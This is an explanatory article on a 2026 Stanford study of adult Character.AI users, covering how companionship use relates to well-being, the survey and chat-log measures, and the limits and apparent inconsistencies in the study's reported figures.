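# Chatbot companionship and well-being: Stanford's 2026 study of Character.AI users

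## The study and the question it asked

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) is a study of adults in the United States who talk to artificial characters on the chatbot platform Character.AI. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and Diyi Yang of Stanford University wrote it with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published it on 4 August 2026, according to El Cronista's *Hablar de los problemas personales con la IA*. The work came out of Yang's computer science laboratory. Its funders included Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the Sloan Foundation and the National Science Foundation, according to Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

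The researchers surveyed 1,131 users and analysed 464,687 messages that 237 of them donated. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them mainly for other things. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The researchers found no evidence that the chatbots made up for this lack of people to confide in.

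### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in November 2021 and opened a test version to the public in September 2022. A user picks a character and types to it, and a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes the replies in that character's voice. Users can also write a new character's greeting and personality description, add sample conversations, and publish the character for others to talk to. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, lists fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and therapists among the personas on offer.

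People use Character.AI for very different purposes. In one donated chat summarised in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the user plays a magician who casts fireballs and reanimates corpses. In another, the user talks to a therapist character about depression and relationship trouble.

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly active users in August 2026, according to El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of emotional attachment to one of the platform's characters. His mother sued, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters. The study covers only adults, and all its data date from before the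 end of January 2025, well before that change.

The platform may not survive. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US firm keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. On 4 November a court approved the bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney has offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and the company plans to wind the platform down if nobody offers to keep it running, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). Disney's bid excludes the platform and the users' chat histories, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, which cites Reuters and gives 30 November as the date of the final sale hearing.

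### What makes a chatbot a companion

An AI companion is a chatbot that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. The definition depends on use, so ChatGPT can be a companion to one person and a proofreader to another, and a Character.AI persona can be just an opponent in a game. *Companionship use* means using a chatbot for social or emotional connection rather than for entertainment, productivity or curiosity. The August study takes these categories from earlier research by Brandtzaeg and Følstad.

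Other studies define companionship use similarly. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* counted respondents as users if, in the past three months, they had turned to a conversational AI for company, to share everyday experiences, to express emotions or to seek reassurance. It counted those who only looked things up or got help with writing as non-users. The questionnaire named general assistants such as DeepSeek and Kimi, but no dedicated companion products.

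Estimates of companionship use depend a good deal on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. Only 4% of all adults, or roughly one chatbot user in twelve, had ever used one for companionship, while 10% had used one for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Companionship use was 7% among adults under 30 and 1% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

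*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey for Elon University in which 27% of US adults who use the internet counted as companion users, nearly seven times Pew's figure. Its category was much wider, covering entertainment, relationship advice, romantic conversation and connection when alone, according to Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*. Of these users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon unit behind the survey. That is about 8% of internet-using adults, much closer to Pew's figure. The two surveys together suggest that somewhere between 4% and 8% of American adults use chatbots for companionship in the narrower sense.

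Companionship is a small part of how people use general assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Researchers who want to observe companionship therefore have reason to study a platform like Character.AI, where it is much easier to find. However, Character.AI users may differ from the larger number of people who occasionally confide in ChatGPT.

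### Compensation and displacement

Earlier findings were mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite some studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard, and others in which using them was associated with greater loneliness, problematic reliance and less offline socializing. Two hypotheses, both older than chatbots, might explain these findings.

*Social compensation* is the hypothesis that people with few human ties turn to other sources of connection and benefit from them. If it is right, someone with one confidant is more likely than most to seek out a chatbot, and ends up better off than an equally isolated person who does not. Someone with nine confidants has little to make up for and should gain little, so companionship use would narrow the gap in well-being between isolated and well-connected people.

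*Social displacement* is the hypothesis that time and attention given to chatbots replace human contact. Someone who spends an evening chatting with a character can't spend it seeing a friend or meeting somebody new. This matters if talking with a chatbot does less for well-being than talking with a person. Zhang and colleagues give reasons to think it does: human relationships involve reciprocity, mutual investment and shared experience, and a long line of research links them to better health. They also cite work on the idea that media use crowds out human contact, going back to a 1998 paper by Kraut, who also co-wrote the August study.

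The displacement hypothesis is less definite about isolated people than the compensation hypothesis is. Someone with one friend has less human contact to lose than someone with nine, but losing it would probably hurt them more. The hypothesis predicts that heavy use leaves both with less company than they would otherwise have had, but not which of them suffers more.

The August study also describes *social substitution*, an idea closely related to displacement. It holds that heavy chatbot use reduces the benefit people get from their human relationships, without necessarily improving their well-being overall. Unlike displacement, which concerns how much human contact people have, substitution concerns how much they benefit from that contact.

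Compensation starts from the premise that isolated people are drawn to chatbots, which is also compatible with displacement. Finding that people with few confidants use chatbots more for company is therefore not evidence for one over the other. The test is whether isolated people who use chatbots this way are better or worse off than isolated people who don't. In the August survey, the researchers asked participants how many people they could confide in but did not measure the hours they spent in company, so the survey provides only indirect evidence about displacement. The researchers added a measure of time spent with others in person in a later follow-up.

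### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence on these hypotheses comes from regressions. A regression is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts one quantity from several others.

Suppose a researcher surveys chatbot users and scores each person's well-being from 1 to 7. Those who use chatbots mainly for companionship average 4.5, and the rest average 5.0. In a regression with companionship use as the only predictor, its *coefficient* would be −0.5. A coefficient is the difference in the predicted score for a one-unit difference in the predictor. Here the predictor is 1 for companionship users and 0 for everyone else, so the coefficient is the gap between the two groups' averages.

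Now suppose that companionship users have two close friends on average and the others have three. Having fewer friends might account for part of the gap. The researcher adds the number of friends to the regression, which comes out as:

well-being = 4.4 + 0.2 × friends − 0.3 × companionship use

Each additional friend is associated with a score 0.2 higher. The coefficient for companionship use has shrunk from −0.5 to −0.3 because the one-friend difference between the groups accounts for the other 0.2. The −0.3 is the average difference in score between companionship users and non-users who have the same number of friends. Researchers call this "holding other things constant", and it works only for things they measured and included in the formula.

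A different sample of 1,000 people would have given a slightly different answer. A *95% confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range, say −0.5 to −0.1. If the researcher repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Since −0.5 to −0.1 leaves out zero, the researcher would call the result statistically significant, usually written p < 0.05. An interval from −0.7 to +0.1 would include zero, but that would not prove there was no difference, because the data would fit a large negative difference just as well. Smaller samples give wider intervals, so results from the 237 people who donated chats are less precise than results from the full survey.

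Many papers also standardise their measures first, converting them to units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. A standardised coefficient of −0.10, often written β = −0.10, means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor score a tenth of a standard deviation lower on the outcome.

The formula above has a built-in assumption that companionship use goes with the same 0.3-point deficit whether a person has no friends or ten. To test for compensation, the researcher has to drop that assumption and add an *interaction term*, which multiplies the two predictors together. The interaction term tests whether one association grows or shrinks with the level of a third variable. Suppose the data had instead produced this:

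well-being = 4.0 + 0.3 × friends + 0.4 × companionship use − 0.2 × (friends × companionship use)

The predicted scores are then:

| Close friends | Other users | Companionship users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | −0.4 |

Companionship users with no friends do better than other users with no friends, and the advantage shrinks as the number of friends rises. Social compensation predicts this pattern for people with few friends. If the interaction term were zero, the last column would show the same number in every row.

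The table can also be read down the columns. Each additional friend is associated with a score 0.3 points higher for other users but only 0.1 points higher for companionship users. Friends seem to benefit companionship users less, as social substitution predicts. A negative interaction term can therefore fit either explanation, so the reader has to check the predicted scores to see whether isolated users gain, well-connected users lose, or both.

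Even a precise coefficient from a one-time survey shows only an association. The −0.3 in the first formula could arise because talking to chatbots for company makes people feel worse, because people who already feel bad seek company from chatbots, or because something outside the formula, such as bereavement or severe shyness, both lowers well-being and leads people to use chatbots. An interaction term has the same weakness, since friendless people who turn to chatbots may differ in other ways from those who don't.

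In a remark quoted in Jenny.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά* (2026), Yutong Zhang said that AI may not be the cause of the problems people face, but may not make them happier either. Asking the same people again months later would show whether the companionship use or the low well-being came first. To rule out outside causes, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without.

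## How the survey measured use and well-being

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They screened for native English speakers in the United States who used Character.AI, and 2,836 people enrolled. Participants qualified if they had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots. Half of those who enrolled (1,417) met these conditions, and 1,131 finished the questionnaire, according to the study's preprint. The questionnaire took about ten minutes, and participants received $4.

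The one-month minimum excludes people who tried the platform and lost interest. But the three-chatbot rule also excludes people who clearly use chatbots for companionship, such as someone who has talked to a single character every evening for a year.

The later follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, which recruited by the same rules, gives the best description of the participants. Most of the 1,182 people in its first wave probably also took part in the August study, since the two groups' average answers to the well-being questions differ by at most 0.02 points. The first-wave participants ranged in age from 18 to 90, with a mean of 30 and a median of 27. Men made up 48.1%, women 46.6% and non-binary people 5.2%. About 59% were in a romantic relationship. About half had used Character.AI for more than a year, 35% for between three months and a year, and the rest for one to three months.

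### The well-being score

The well-being score is the average of six statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers took the statements from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, a questionnaire with 54 statements in 18 groups of three. They reversed the answers to the two negative statements so that a higher number means better well-being. The last column shows where each statement belongs in the original inventory, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

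| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation | Heading in the original inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with my life | 4.99 | 1.66 | Subjective well-being |
| I feel good most of the time | 4.94 | 1.65 | Subjective well-being |
| I feel bad most of the time (reversed) | 4.57 | 1.78 | Subjective well-being |
| I feel lonely (reversed) | 4.20 | 1.87 | Relationship |
| There are people who give me support and encouragement | 5.52 | 1.33 | Relationship |
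| I feel a sense of belonging in my community | 4.52 | 1.71 | Relationship |

The six means average 4.79, somewhat above the scale's midpoint of 4. The typical participant was doing fairly well, and "lower well-being" in this study means lower than that typical level. The six statements cannot diagnose depression or any other disorder. Readers also cannot compare the scores directly with those from the original questionnaire, because *Brief Inventory of Thriving* (Su, Tay and Diener, 2014) offers five possible answers and the Stanford team offered seven.

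Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was 0.88 for the score. Alpha approaches 1 as people's answers to the different statements rise and fall together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. It also makes it possible to work out how widely the combined score varied between people, which a reader needs in order to judge whether a gap between two groups is large. For a scale with *k* items:

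α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

The six variances (squared standard deviations) in the table add up to 16.8. With k = 6 and α = 0.88, the variance of the total is about 63, so its standard deviation is 7.9. Dividing by six gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 for the average. A half-point gap between two groups would then be a little under 0.4 standard deviations, which falls between psychologists' conventional values for a small and a medium difference.

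A high alpha does not show what the statements jointly measure. Half of the score comes from statements in the original inventory's relationships category. Suppose two people are equally satisfied with their lives and feel good equally often, but one is two points lonelier. That difference alone lowers the lonelier person's score by a third of a point. If that person also scores two points lower on support and on belonging, the gap grows to a full point.

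Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, so any association between companionship use and the well-being score may come partly from the half of the score that covers relationships. An analysis using only the three statements on satisfaction and feelings would help show how much.

To keep the survey short, the researchers used one statement per topic. They report choosing the one with the highest *loading*, meaning the one that most closely tracks what its group of three has in common. For two of the six topics, however, *Comprehensive and Brief Inventory of Thriving* lists a higher loading for a statement they didn't use. They used "I feel good most of the time", but "I feel happy most of the time" has a higher loading in all five samples listed there. They also asked about belonging in one's community, but belonging in one's state or province has a higher loading. The first substitution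 hardly matters, since the two statements are nearly synonyms. The second probably ties the score a little more closely to a person's everyday social life.

### Interaction intensity

The researchers adapted their measure of intensity from a scale for Facebook use. It has seven items and an alpha of 0.86. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives these averages:

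| Item | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chatbots the person can talk to about private matters | 1–6 | 2.89 | 1.42 |
| Time per day on Character.AI in the past week | 1–6 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| Chatbots are part of everyday activity | 1–7 | 4.57 | 1.77 |
| Proud to tell people about using chatbots | 1–7 | 4.10 | 2.00 |
| Chatbots are part of the daily routine | 1–7 | 4.51 | 1.78 |
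| Feels out of touch after a while without them | 1–7 | 3.59 | 1.91 |
| Would be sorry if they were no longer available | 1–7 | 5.01 | 1.72 |

On the time item, a score of 2 means 10 to 30 minutes a day and 3 means 31 to 60 minutes, so a typical participant spent around half an hour a day. Time is only one of the seven items, which the researchers standardised and averaged, giving each the same weight.

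Going from 10–30 minutes of use a day to 2–3 hours is three steps on the time question, or about two standard deviations, and raises the intensity score by 0.28. Going from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on the pride question is six steps, or three standard deviations, and raises the score by 0.43. Someone who uses Character.AI for half an hour a day and is proud of it can therefore score higher than someone who uses it for three hours and is ashamed of it.

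The score for "intense use" combines time with pride, regret and feeling out of touch, so a reader who takes it to mean long hours will misread the results. Pride is a particular problem because confident people with accepting friends are probably more willing to tell others about their chatbots and are also likely to be happier. Regret and feeling out of touch are closer to attachment or dependence.

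The researchers checked whether the seven items belonged together by comparing a model with a single underlying intensity to one that separated behaviour (the first two items) from attitude (the other five). The two-part model fitted significantly better, but the improvement was small and the two parts correlated at 0.88, so people high on one were usually high on the other. The study's results were also essentially the same with one score or two, which is a fair reason to prefer the simpler score. But the check did not isolate time, because the behaviour part also includes the number of chatbots a person can confide in.

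Even the time item is an estimate from memory. *Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022) found that people's beliefs about Facebook changed the link between time spent and well-being more when users estimated their own time than when the time came from server logs. Self-reported time may thus partly reflect how people feel about a platform.

### Self-disclosure

Self-disclosure means telling a chatbot personal thoughts, feelings or experiences. The survey measured it with seven statements rated from 1 to 7 (alpha = 0.89). For example, participants rated how much they agreed that they could be more open with a character chatbot (mean 5.29), felt less shy with one (5.49) and found it easier to disclose personal information to one (4.95). The average across all seven statements was about 5.1, so participants tended to agree.

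These seven statements measure comfort, so a participant could agree with all of them without ever having told a chatbot anything personal. The donated chats show more directly what people told the chatbots.

Most of the statements are also comparisons, such as feeling *more* open or *less* embarrassed, presumably than when talking to people. Someone who finds people intimidating has more reason to agree with these statements than someone who is at ease with everyone. The scale therefore probably measures some social anxiety as well as willingness to confide, and social anxiety could lower well-being by itself.

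Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which affects both the disclosure and intensity scales. Agreeing raises the score on all seven disclosure statements and on five of the seven intensity items. It also raises the well-being score on four of the six well-being statements and lowers it on the other two. This tendency could make keen chatbot users look slightly happier than they are.

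### Close network size

The researchers measured human support with two questions adapted from the Lubben Social Network Scale. These asked how many relatives and how many friends the participant felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. The possible answers were none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more. Scoring the answers from 1 to 6 and adding the two scores gives a total from 2 to 12. The mean total was 5.73, the median 6 and the standard deviation 1.98.

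The same total can represent different numbers of confidants. A score of 6 could mean two relatives and two friends, or no relatives and five to eight friends. Going from no friends to one adds a point, and so does going from eight to nine. That may be sensible, since a first confidant probably matters more than a ninth, but it means that a one-point difference doesn't correspond to a fixed number of people.

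The long version of Boston College's *Lubben Social Network Scale* has 18 questions, including how many relatives a person sees or hears from at least once a month. The August survey used only the questions about confidants, so someone with two close friends in another city scores the same as someone who has dinner with two close friends every week.

The measures of network size and well-being partly overlap. A person with nobody to talk to about private matters will find it hard to agree that "there are people who give me support and encouragement", so the two scores are bound to be somewhat associated. This makes network size look more important for well-being than it would if the outcome were, say, life satisfaction alone.

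The intensity scale uses almost the same question about chatbots, with the same answer bands, so the results can be compared. The average answer was 2.89 for chatbots and 2.87 for humans, with the human figure calculated by adding the scores for relatives and friends and dividing by two. On average, participants had about as many chatbots to confide in as they had friends or relatives.

### One main purpose

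The researchers measured primary purpose with a single question about participants' main use for character chatbots. Participants could pick productivity, entertainment, a social or relational purpose, curiosity or "other". The researchers counted only the social or relational answer as companionship use. About 130 participants (11.8%) picked it.

The wording of that option combines seeing chatbots as a personal, human-like form of interaction with using them to strengthen social interactions with other people. A man who rehearses small talk with a character before a party fits the second description, so he counts as a companionship user alongside someone who has stopped going to parties. If chatbots displace human contact, he is the opposite of the user the researchers were looking for, because he is using one to prepare for human contact.

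The survey let participants choose only one main purpose for using chatbots, which hides mixed motives. In their own words, 41.4% of participants described their relationship with chatbots in terms that fit more than one category. Among those who did not choose companionship as their main purpose, 46.8% used words such as "friend" or "companion". By that count, about 470 of the roughly 1,000 people in this comparison group get some company from chatbots.

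It's hard to say which way this biases the results. If chatbot companionship is associated with lower well-being, including those 470 people in the comparison group makes the gap look smaller than it is. But people who name companionship as their *main* purpose may be unusual in other ways. Two people might enjoy the stories and the company equally, yet the one with plenty of friends might tick "entertainment" while the one without friends ticks the social option, because company is what they lack. Their answers would then partly reflect their need for company, and only partly what they do with chatbots.

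The researchers evidently came to see asking people to choose one purpose as a weakness. In the second wave of the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how much they used Character.AI for each purpose, because the earlier answers had shown that people often had several. For the August study, they supplemented the single-choice question with the description and chat-log measures, which do not depend on picking one purpose.

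### Who the sample can speak for

The participants were American adults, native English speakers, who take online surveys for money and regularly used Character.AI. The percentages are the least safe to generalise. The proportion who named companionship as their main purpose, 11.8%, may not hold even for Character.AI users as a whole, many of whom would never sign up to Prolific. Associations can generalise better, since a link between two things may hold in a group that is unrepresentative in other respects. But that is an assumption, and the researchers caution that Character.AI's huge range of characters may encourage patterns of use that differ from those on other platforms.

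The lack of teenagers is a major limitation of the study. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teens had used an AI companion. Teens' social lives change faster than adults', and a study with a median age in the late twenties gives little basis for predicting how chatbots affect teenagers.

The survey also left out people who had already stopped using the platform, and there may be many of them. Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up about a year later, 108 had quit. Some people may quit because chatbots make them miserable, and others because they have made friends and no longer want a chatbot. Omitting these two groups would bias the results in opposite directions.

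Paid surveys also attract people who care more about the payment than about answering carefully. In replies quoted in the supplement, one participant who was asked how chatbots had helped them personally wrote about what "some users" do with virtual assistants, and another explained that mental health chatbots provide strategies based on cognitive behavioural therapy. These read like general descriptions, possibly copied or written by a chatbot. Others praised the accuracy of the information they found, but Character.AI's chatbots play fictional characters, so these participants may have had a different product in mind. A few quotations can't show how common such replies were. Careless answers usually add noise, which tends to hide real associations, though carelessly agreeing with survey statements can also create false ones. The 237 people who donated their chats did show that they used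 Character.AI.

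## What the donated chat logs add

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The researchers also asked participants for their chat logs, and 237 participants, about one in five, shared some. The researchers used these logs to measure companionship use without relying on people's explanations of why they use chatbots.

### From conversation to category

Donors installed a Google Chrome extension the researchers had written. It exported their Character.AI history to a file on their own computer, where they could read it, remove anything sensitive and decide which conversations to share. They uploaded the file at the end of the survey and received $20, five times the payment for the survey.

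The final data set has 4,664 chat sessions, about 20 per donor, with roughly 100 messages in each. The conversations date from 23 November 2022 to 25 January 2025. Character.AI may have changed its moderation or its models in that time, but the researchers had no access to its records and could not tell whether such changes affected the chats. Some chats may be much older than the donors' answers about well-being, which describe their lives in general at the time of the survey.

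A session begins with the character's greeting, so if someone returns to the same chat every night for months, the whole conversation probably counts as one session, the same as a five-minute game. Yet people who do this are especially likely to have something like a relationship with the character.

The researchers used two language models to sort the sessions. Llama 3-70B, which ran on their own server to keep the raw chats private, summarised the purpose of each session in up to two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the summary to assign the session to one of four categories: productivity, entertainment, relational or curiosity. The researchers treat relational sessions as companionship, so the chat-log measure is the share of a donor's sessions in that category.

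The researchers gave the models conflicting instructions, which are printed in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. They told Llama not to infer any intent beyond what the conversation stated, but told GPT-4o to infer the most likely category whenever a summary did not state the purpose. GPT-4o therefore had to classify a love scene as a game or an attachment from a two-sentence summary that was supposed to leave out unstated motives.

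The wording of the summaries may also have influenced GPT-4o. The researchers gave Llama four example summaries to imitate, including one in which the user talks to the chatbot "as a sexual partner" and one in which the chatbot is a friend. Many of the published summaries have the same form, with a user who "interacts with the chatbot as a romantic partner". This wording suggests a relationship even if the user was writing a story.

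The measure is also the share of a donor's sessions that were for companionship, not the number. A donor with two sessions, both for companionship, scores 100%, while a donor with 50 companionship sessions out of 100 scores 50% despite having had far more companionship sessions.

GPT-4o also produced the description measure by categorizing the few keywords each participant gave for their relationship with chatbots. It could assign more than one category here, so "friend and tool" counted as both companionship and productivity. The survey question offered four sample answers. "Friend" and "partner" are companionship words, and the researchers told GPT-4o to treat "system" and "tool" as productivity. A participant in a hurry could copy a sample answer and end up in either category.

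"Partner" is particularly ambiguous because it can mean a lover or someone to write stories with. In the study's preprint, 11.8% of participants described a chatbot in romantic terms, such as "partner" or "boyfriend". In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues grouped the descriptions differently, and only 3.3% of the 331 people who kept using chatbots had described a romantic or intimate partner in the first survey. The share with any companionship description changed much less. A newer model, GPT-5 mini, identified such descriptions for 173 of the 331, or 52%, close to the 51.0% in the August study.

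### How the researchers checked the models

Three people checked samples of the models' output. The table gives their average agreement with the model and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how well the three agreed with one another.

| Task | Model | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying relationship descriptions | GPT-4o | 92% | 0.87 |
| Summarising sessions | Llama 3-70B | 97% | 0.95 |
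| Classifying session summaries | GPT-4o | 93% | 0.84 |
| Labelling self-disclosure in messages | Llama 3-70B | 92% | 0.89 |

Kappa allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so values of 0.84 and above are high. If 90% of sessions belong to one of two categories, two people who assigned categories at random in those proportions would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two people who agreed 92% of the time on those sessions would therefore have a kappa of only 0.56.

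These results are good but have limits. The check on relationship descriptions used only 50 examples, so the 92% agreement rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 97%. For the sessions, the checkers saw the model's answer and judged whether it was accurate. People tend to accept an answer they are shown more readily than they would have produced it themselves, so agreement might have been lower if the checkers had labeled the sessions without seeing the model's answers.

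The checks also can't show what a user meant. Three people may all agree that a chat with a vampire boyfriend is "relational" because they apply the same definition to the same text, but only the user knows whether the character was a source of comfort or just part of a story.

The researchers identified recurring themes with TopicGPT, which has a language model propose topics and assign texts to them. They checked the results with an *intrusion test*, in which a checker saw six summaries, five from one topic and one from another, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The checkers were right 93.3% of the time for chat topics, 96.7% for participants' comments on how chatbots had affected them, and 97.6% for self-disclosure topics. This suggests that people can tell the topics apart, though the topics' names could still be misleading.

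### How common companionship use is

The three measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Group | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-purpose measure | All 1,131 participants | 11.8% chose companionship |
| Description measure | All 1,131 participants | 51.0% used companionship words |
| Chat logs | Donors | 92.9% had at least one companionship session |

Much of this gap exists because the rows measure different things. The first row counts people for whom companionship mattered most, while the last counts anyone who had at least one companionship session. Someone who plays fantasy games every evening and once tells a character about a bad day at work belongs only in the last row. The 93% figure therefore doesn't mean that 93% of users have an AI companion.

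The "at least one" count is also very sensitive to labelling mistakes by GPT-4o. Suppose it wrongly labelled 5% of non-companionship sessions as companionship. A donor with 20 sessions and no companionship use would then have a 64% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same error rate would raise that donor's *share* of companionship sessions only from zero to about 5%. The chat-log measure that the researchers used in their regressions is therefore less sensitive to these mistakes than the 92.9% figure.

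The 92.9% figure also conflicts with other numbers in the preprint. Of the 237 donors, 30 (12.7%) chose companionship as their main purpose, and 47.8% of the other 207 had at least one companionship session. Even if all 30 had one too, the total would be 129 donors, or 54%. To reach 92.9%, about 86% of donors would have had to choose companionship as their main purpose.

At least one of the two percentages must therefore be misdescribed. Perhaps 47.8% is a share of *sessions*, meaning that nearly half of all sessions among donors with another main purpose involved companionship. It would then be unsurprising for more than nine in ten donors to have at least one such session. Alternatively, 47.8% may be a share of people, and 92.9% may be the misdescribed figure.

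The arithmetic is inconclusive about which of the two readings is right. 47.8% equals 99 out of 207 people, which favours the second reading, but about one in five percentages with one decimal place would match a group of that size by chance. Neither donor count gives exactly 92.9%. The nearest possible shares are 92.8% of 237 donors and 93.0% of 244, the number in earlier versions of the preprint. The 92.9% could still be a share of donors if a few had no sessions that the models could classify.

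On either reading, at least four times as many donors had companionship sessions in their chats as named companionship as their main purpose. The true share of donors with at least one such session could be anywhere from about half to more than nine in ten. This uncertainty does not affect the regressions on well-being, which use each donor's own share of sessions.

### The change from 244 donors to 237

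The first version of the preprint had 244 donors, 4,363 sessions and 413,509 messages. The final version has seven fewer donors but 301 more sessions and about 51,000 more messages.

The researchers probably had 244 sets of chats from the start but could match only 237 to usable survey answers, which would explain the missing seven. An earlier version of the preprint gives the number of donors as 244 when comparing them with other participants, but the percentages fit 237. The shares of donors choosing productivity, entertainment, companionship and curiosity were 13.5%, 65.8%, 12.7% and 8.0%, which correspond to 32, 156, 30 and 19 people, or 237 in total. No whole number of people out of 244 gives 65.8%.

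That would explain the smaller number of donors but not the larger number of sessions. Dropping people can only reduce the number of sessions, so the researchers must also have added sessions or changed how they counted them.

### What people talked about

TopicGPT sorted the conversations into six themes. The right-hand column shows the first preprint's shares as numbers of people, assuming they are shares of its 244 donors.

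| Theme | Published share | People out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and social support | 80.33% | 196 |
| Collaborative storytelling and playing characters | 77.87% | 190 |
| Romantic and intimate roleplay | 68.03% | 166 |
| Risky and dark roleplay | 30.74% | 75 |
| Debates and strategic analysis | 24.59% | 60 |
| Philosophical and moral questions | 22.95% | 56 |

These figures seem to be shares of donors, although the researchers describe them as shares of sessions. All six percentages match whole numbers of donors to two decimal places, and two of them (77.87% and 22.95%) can't be shares of 4,363 sessions, because no whole number of sessions gives them. So the figures probably don't show that four out of five donated chats involved people seeking support, or that two out of three involved romance.

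The six shares add up to 305%, or about three themes for each unit counted, which also suggests that the units are people rather than sessions. Three themes would be a lot for one session, especially as TopicGPT worked from short summaries, but they are plausible for a person with 18 sessions.

The researchers may instead have analysed a smaller set of sessions that happens to fit these numbers, but they more likely counted people. In that case, at least once, 80% of donors sought emotional or social support and 68% took part in romantic roleplay. The percentages would not measure how much of their chatting donors spent on either. A donor with one romantic scene in 50 sessions would count the same as a donor who roleplayed romance in every session.

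This reading is also relevant to the puzzling 92.9% figure. If 80% of donors sought support from a chatbot, it would be odd for only 54% to have had any companionship session. It is possible, though, because a session could have several themes but only one category. GPT-4o might have classified a fantasy adventure with a comforting scene as entertainment, while TopicGPT also listed it under support.

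The dark roleplay theme ranges from insults to violence. In one example, a romantic scene turns into murder. In another, the user describes making and selling methamphetamine, and it is unclear from the summary whether this is a confession or a scene borrowed from crime fiction.

#### Self-disclosure in the messages

The survey measured how comfortable people felt confiding in chatbots. For the donated chats, the researchers used Llama 3-70B to find messages in which users confided in them. They told it to ignore what users said as a fictional character, but to include real experiences that came up during roleplay. They also excluded passing remarks, such as mentions of being tired.

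Llama labelled each disclosure as high or low. In the preprint, the most common topics among conversations with high self-disclosure were emotional distress (60.8%), desire for romantic connection (41.4%) and current difficulties in life (31.5%). Suicidal thoughts appeared in 18.0% and substance use in 17.5%. Examples in the supplement include bereavement, sexual assault, a parent's drug use and having nobody to turn to. Conversations with low self-disclosure were more often about philosophical views (26.2%) or limits on what the user could learn or understand (12.9%).

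The 18% figure covers only conversations that already contained high self-disclosure, from a small group of donors who were less happy than other participants. It does not show that 18% of Character.AI users are suicidal. It may also be a share of people rather than conversations, as the theme figures seem to be.

The "high" label is broader than these topics suggest. The researchers' instructions count personal details such as age, location and gender as high self-disclosure, so a user who mentions living in Ohio could get the same label as one who describes a trauma. Llama also can't always distinguish role-play from sincere messages. A message about wanting to die might come from a user in danger or from one playing a soldier in a war story. Even so, some users clearly bring grave problems to these chatbots, which a survey question about feeling "less shy" would not have revealed.

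### Does roleplay count as companionship?

The answer greatly affects the chat-log measure because many donors roleplayed and about two-thirds said they used chatbots mainly for entertainment.

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt that romantic chats are usually companionship. They collected the public profiles of 5.76 million Character.AI characters and analysed 2,468 of them, a mix of the most popular and a random sample. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities of Character.AI users. They found that people mainly used the platform for intimate roleplay resembling romantic fiction and for exploring stories and imaginary worlds, contrary to the popular view that people come to chatbots for companionship.

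Many of the intimate characters were young men with power over the user, such as a boss or a mafia boyfriend, and a substantial number of the descriptions involved violence or unequal power. Plenty of people enjoy reading about violent criminals they would not want as partners. Kieserman and colleagues place the platform in a longer tradition of fan fiction and text roleplay on sites such as LiveJournal and Discord, where people improvised love scenes with strangers long before they could do so with chatbots.

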